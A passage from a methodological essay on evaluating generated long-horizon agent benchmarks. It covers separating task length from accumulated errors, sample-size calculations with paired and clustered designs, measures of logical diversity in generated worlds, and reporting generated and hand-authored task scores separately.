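StaminaBench controls length through the number of requests. Each request changes code that the agent has already written, so an early mistake can cause trouble later. But the code also grows to up to 6,000 lines, and a typical set of tests grows from 20–30 to more than 100. A late request may therefore be harder than an early one even if the agent's code has no mistakes up to that point.

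*EvoCode-Bench* (2026) separates these effects by testing the same round of work both in a continuing session and from a correct copy of everything up to that point. If an agent does worse in the continuing session, its own earlier work or the long conversation is probably responsible. The main score for continuing sessions counts the best of four attempts, while the score from a correct copy uses one, so a fair comparison requires the same number of attempts for both.

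The feedback an agent receives also has to stay the same across versions. In StaminaBench, GLM-5 passed an average of 57 turns with detailed error messages, but only 10.7 when it was told only that something had failed. Changing the software that ran the agent lowered its score from 57 to 15.1. A bias measured with one set-up may therefore not apply to another.

### When the difference grows with length

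If coherence matters more in long tasks, the difference between coherent and incoherent versions should grow with length. But it can also grow when coherence helps equally at every step. The earlier calculation, in which clues reduce the error rate from 5% to 2.5% per step, gives these success rates:

| Steps | Without clues | With clues | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 88% | 11 |
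| 10 | 60% | 78% | 18 |
| 20 | 36% | 60% | 24 |
| 40 | 13% | 36% | 23 |

By 80 steps, the difference would be only about 12 points, because both scores would be close to zero. A builder who tested only at 20 and 80 steps might wrongly conclude that coherence mattered less in long tasks.

Someone using the scores needs the difference in points at the relevant task length. To test whether coherence helps more per step in long tasks, the builder can convert each score into an equivalent step accuracy by taking its nth root, where n is the number of steps. For example, a score of 36% on a 20-step task is equivalent to a step accuracy of about 95%, since 0.36^(1/20) ≈ 0.95. If the gap in step accuracy also widens with length, coherence has a larger effect at each step of a long task.

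### Comparing models and people

The builder should run several models on the same tasks, because coherence may help some more than others. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) provides a suitable statistical model, originally for comparing the software that runs coding agents. With versions of the world in place of that software, it becomes

logit Pr(success) = αₜ + βₘ + γᵥ + δₘᵥ

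The logit is the logarithm of the odds of success. The terms αₜ, βₘ and γᵥ represent the task, the model and the version, while δₘᵥ shows whether the version affects some models more than others. If δₘᵥ differs much between models, the generator may rank them in the wrong order. Tasks that every model passes, or every model fails, in every version contribute nothing to these estimates, so the builder needs tasks of intermediate difficulty. The builder can add an interaction between version and task length to test whether the version's effect changes in longer tasks.

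The builder can check the results by having people try the tasks. Each person should see only one version of a task, since they would remember the solution, so the builder can rotate the versions among people. If people and models both do worse without a second copy of a clue, that copy probably gave useful information. If only the models do worse, they may depend on repetition more than people do. Testing a few people can also reveal tasks that only their author can solve.

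### How many tasks?

Suppose an agent passes 50% of tasks in the generated version and 60% in the coherent version. The builder wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, using a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no difference. If the two versions use unrelated tasks, each needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% targets. The study therefore takes 770 runs.

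Matched pairs, in which the agent attempts both versions of each task, usually need fewer. The results might look like this:

| | Passes coherent version | Fails coherent version |
|---|---|---|
| Passes generated version | 40% | 10% |
| Fails generated version | 20% | 30% |

The agent's result changes in 30% of pairs, and 10 points more of them favour the coherent version. McNemar's test uses only the pairs that change and asks whether they favour one version more than chance would explain. The builder needs about

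n = (1.96 × √0.30 + 0.84 × √(0.30 − 0.10²))² / 0.10² ≈ 233

pairs, or 466 runs. This is cheaper because a task that is hard in one version tends to be hard in the other. If the two results were unrelated, half the pairs would change, and the builder would need about 390 pairs, so matching would save nothing.

*Abliterated, but Better?* (2026), a paired comparison of cybersecurity agents, reports all four cells of such tables and uses an exact form of McNemar's test. With this test, 20 pairs provide little evidence. At the rates in the table, only about six pairs would have different outcomes in the two versions. If all six favoured the coherent version, the p-value would be 0.03, but if only five did, it would be 0.22. StaminaBench counts turns, which gives more information per scenario than a pass or fail, but with 20 scenarios, chance could still affect the result considerably.

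Smaller effects need much larger studies. To detect a difference between 50% and 55% with unrelated tasks, the builder would need about 1,560 tasks per version. Detecting that the bias is 10 points larger in long tasks than in short ones takes about four times as many runs as detecting a 10-point bias, because the builder has to estimate two differences and compare them.

Long tasks make this measurement expensive. Sobal and colleagues estimate that running 20 of their 100-turn scenarios with GPT-5.5 would cost about $22,700, or $1,135 each. At that price, 466 runs would cost about $530,000, so most builders would have to use shorter tasks or cheaper models.

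With four features, several lengths and several models, some differences will look significant by chance. The builder should choose a few main comparisons in advance and include one where the true effect should be zero, such as renaming Harlow Print to another ordinary company name. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026), a screen with no minimum effect size let through 12 of 53 edits that had not changed the content. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check that compares two samples from the same model.

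### Why tasks from one world count for less

The figure of 233 pairs holds only if the pairs are independent, and pairs from the same world are not. If a company's chat is unusually clear, moving clues into the chat will do less harm in all of that company's tasks. Matching removes the difficulty that a world adds equally to both versions of a task, but not the world's effect on the difference between them.

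If the builder takes ten pairs from each world and their differences have a correlation of 0.1, the builder needs 1.9 times as many pairs, or about 443 from 45 worlds, by the formula used earlier for tasks from one world. The builder could instead take one pair from each of 233 worlds. Taking one pair per world is practical with a task-first generator but takes a lot of work with a world-first one.

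Ignoring these connections can produce many false findings. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* reports that tests designed to raise false alarms 5% of the time did so 38% to 46% of the time when they treated related items as independent. Resampling whole groups of related items reduced this to 8.5% to 8.8%. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, notes that standard errors can more than triple when an analysis accounts for repeated answers to the same question. If the standard error triples, the builder needs nine times as many tasks for the same precision.

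To resample worlds, a program draws them at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as in the original study. It keeps all the runs from each world together and recalculates the bias. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate confidence interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also provides formulas that account for matching and groups of related tasks.

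Resampling can't make up for having very few worlds. In AGIBenchmark, Zhu and colleagues resample whole families of tasks, but because each group has only three families, they don't treat the result as a confidence statement about future tasks. Adding attempts or models doesn't help either, because it only adds runs in the same worlds.

### Measuring variety

The builder also needs to know what the generator produces, since a precise estimate of bias is of limited use if all the tasks are alike. The survey by Li and colleagues divides quality into correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity:

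- **Correctness** checks usually run a known solution and the verifier. They can miss a mistake that appears in both.
- **Diversity** checks often remove tasks with similar descriptions or count the kinds of tool involved. They don't show whether an agent has to make different decisions.
- **Complexity** measures include the number of steps or tools and the scores of strong models or people. A high count may reflect repetitive work, and a low score may come from a faulty task.
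- **Fidelity** checks compare an environment with the real system or behaviour it imitates. A realistic payment screen can still contain a company with no past.

Researchers sometimes judge an environment by how much agents improve after training in it. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025) calls this an indirect sign of quality and notes a lack of direct measures of realism and interactivity.

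*The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) describes a generator that gradually changes its environments, and measures their variety partly with Jaccard distance. For two sets of tools, this is the share of the tools in either set that aren't in both. But versions A and C of the Harlow Print task use the same five apps, so their distance would be zero, even though C requires much more investigation.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicEnvGen*, come closer to measuring such differences in decisions. Their program generates household worlds for testing robots. It lists the conditions that affect what the robot should do, such as whether a window is open, and defines logical diversity as

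LD(E) = |conditions that appear in E| / |all possible conditions|

where E is the set of generated environments. The program writes a decision tree for each part of the task, then selects a small set of worlds that covers every path through the trees.

To test this method, Wang and colleagues wrote one correct and three faulty robot programs for each of 50 tasks. With the model DeepSeek-v3.2, LogicEnvGen's worlds covered 99% of the paths in the correct decision trees and exposed 93% of the faulty programs. Worlds from Holodeck, an earlier method that focuses on realistic rooms, covered 37% and exposed 25%. This is good evidence that test worlds can look realistic and still lack logical variety.

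However, LD can reach 100% even when some combinations of conditions never occur. Suppose a builder makes two offices for the Harlow Print task. In one, the finance manager is away and the invoice is for €1,500. In the other, she is at work and the invoice is for €4,200. The two offices cover her being away and at work, and amounts below and above the €2,000 threshold, so LD is 100%. But the agent never has to find her deputy, because the only invoice that requires approval arrives when she is available. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less suitable for tasks with closely connected parts or a strict order, which often matter most for long-horizon reasoning.

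### Counting clues

To measure the links within a world, the builder can go through the reference solution and record where the agent finds each fact and where it uses it. The share of facts found in one app and used in another shows how connected the task is. The number of steps between reading a fact and using it shows how long each link is. In CompoWorld's Frostbyte task, the agent used the meetup time 24 actions after reading it. In the seven-visit version of the Harlow Print task, the agent used every clue on the visit right after the one where it found it.

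These counts can still overstate what the task requires. The agent might guess the fact, find another copy or look it up again just before using it. The builder can test whether a clue is necessary by deleting every copy and running the task again. If agents still pass at the same rate, the task probably doesn't depend on it. Counting copies and contradictions separately would also show whether agents are getting extra help or conflicting information.

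None of these counts measures whether people would find the situation believable. Expert review helps, and language models are an imperfect substitute. *RSI-Forge* (2026) describes a generator that turns research papers into tasks for AI agents. On a five-point scale, experts gave the tasks an average of 3.09 for leaving room for progress beyond a single idea, while AI judges gave them 3.98. Some experts had seen agents' results that the AI judges had not, which may explain part of the gap.

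### When to use a mixed suite

If the bias is about the same for every relevant model and length, the builder can correct the generator's scores. If the bias varies, or if nobody can make coherent versions of the generated tasks, a mixture of generated and hand-authored tasks is better. A mixture is especially useful when a company needs to know whether an agent is good enough to work unsupervised. The generated tasks provide many controlled comparisons, while the hand-authored ones can include situations that the generator never produces.

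The ratings in *RSI-Forge* suggest that generated and hand-made tasks can complement each other. AI judges rated the generated tasks higher for distinguishing good solutions from bad ones and for resisting shortcuts. They rated a hand-made set higher for staying difficult as agents improve.

The builder should report scores on generated and hand-authored tasks separately. An agent that passes 80% of 900 generated tasks and 40% of 100 hand-authored ones scores 76% overall, which hides its poor result on the hand-authored tasks. That result is uncertain by about 10 points either way, even if the tasks are independent. The 40-point gap may have causes other than coherence, but it is a good reason to investigate before trusting the score on generated tasks.

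Hand-authored tasks are less important when a developer only wants to know whether a small change has improved a model. The generator's bias will probably affect both versions of the model similarly, so a large set of fresh generated tasks can detect an improvement that 100 hand-authored tasks would miss.
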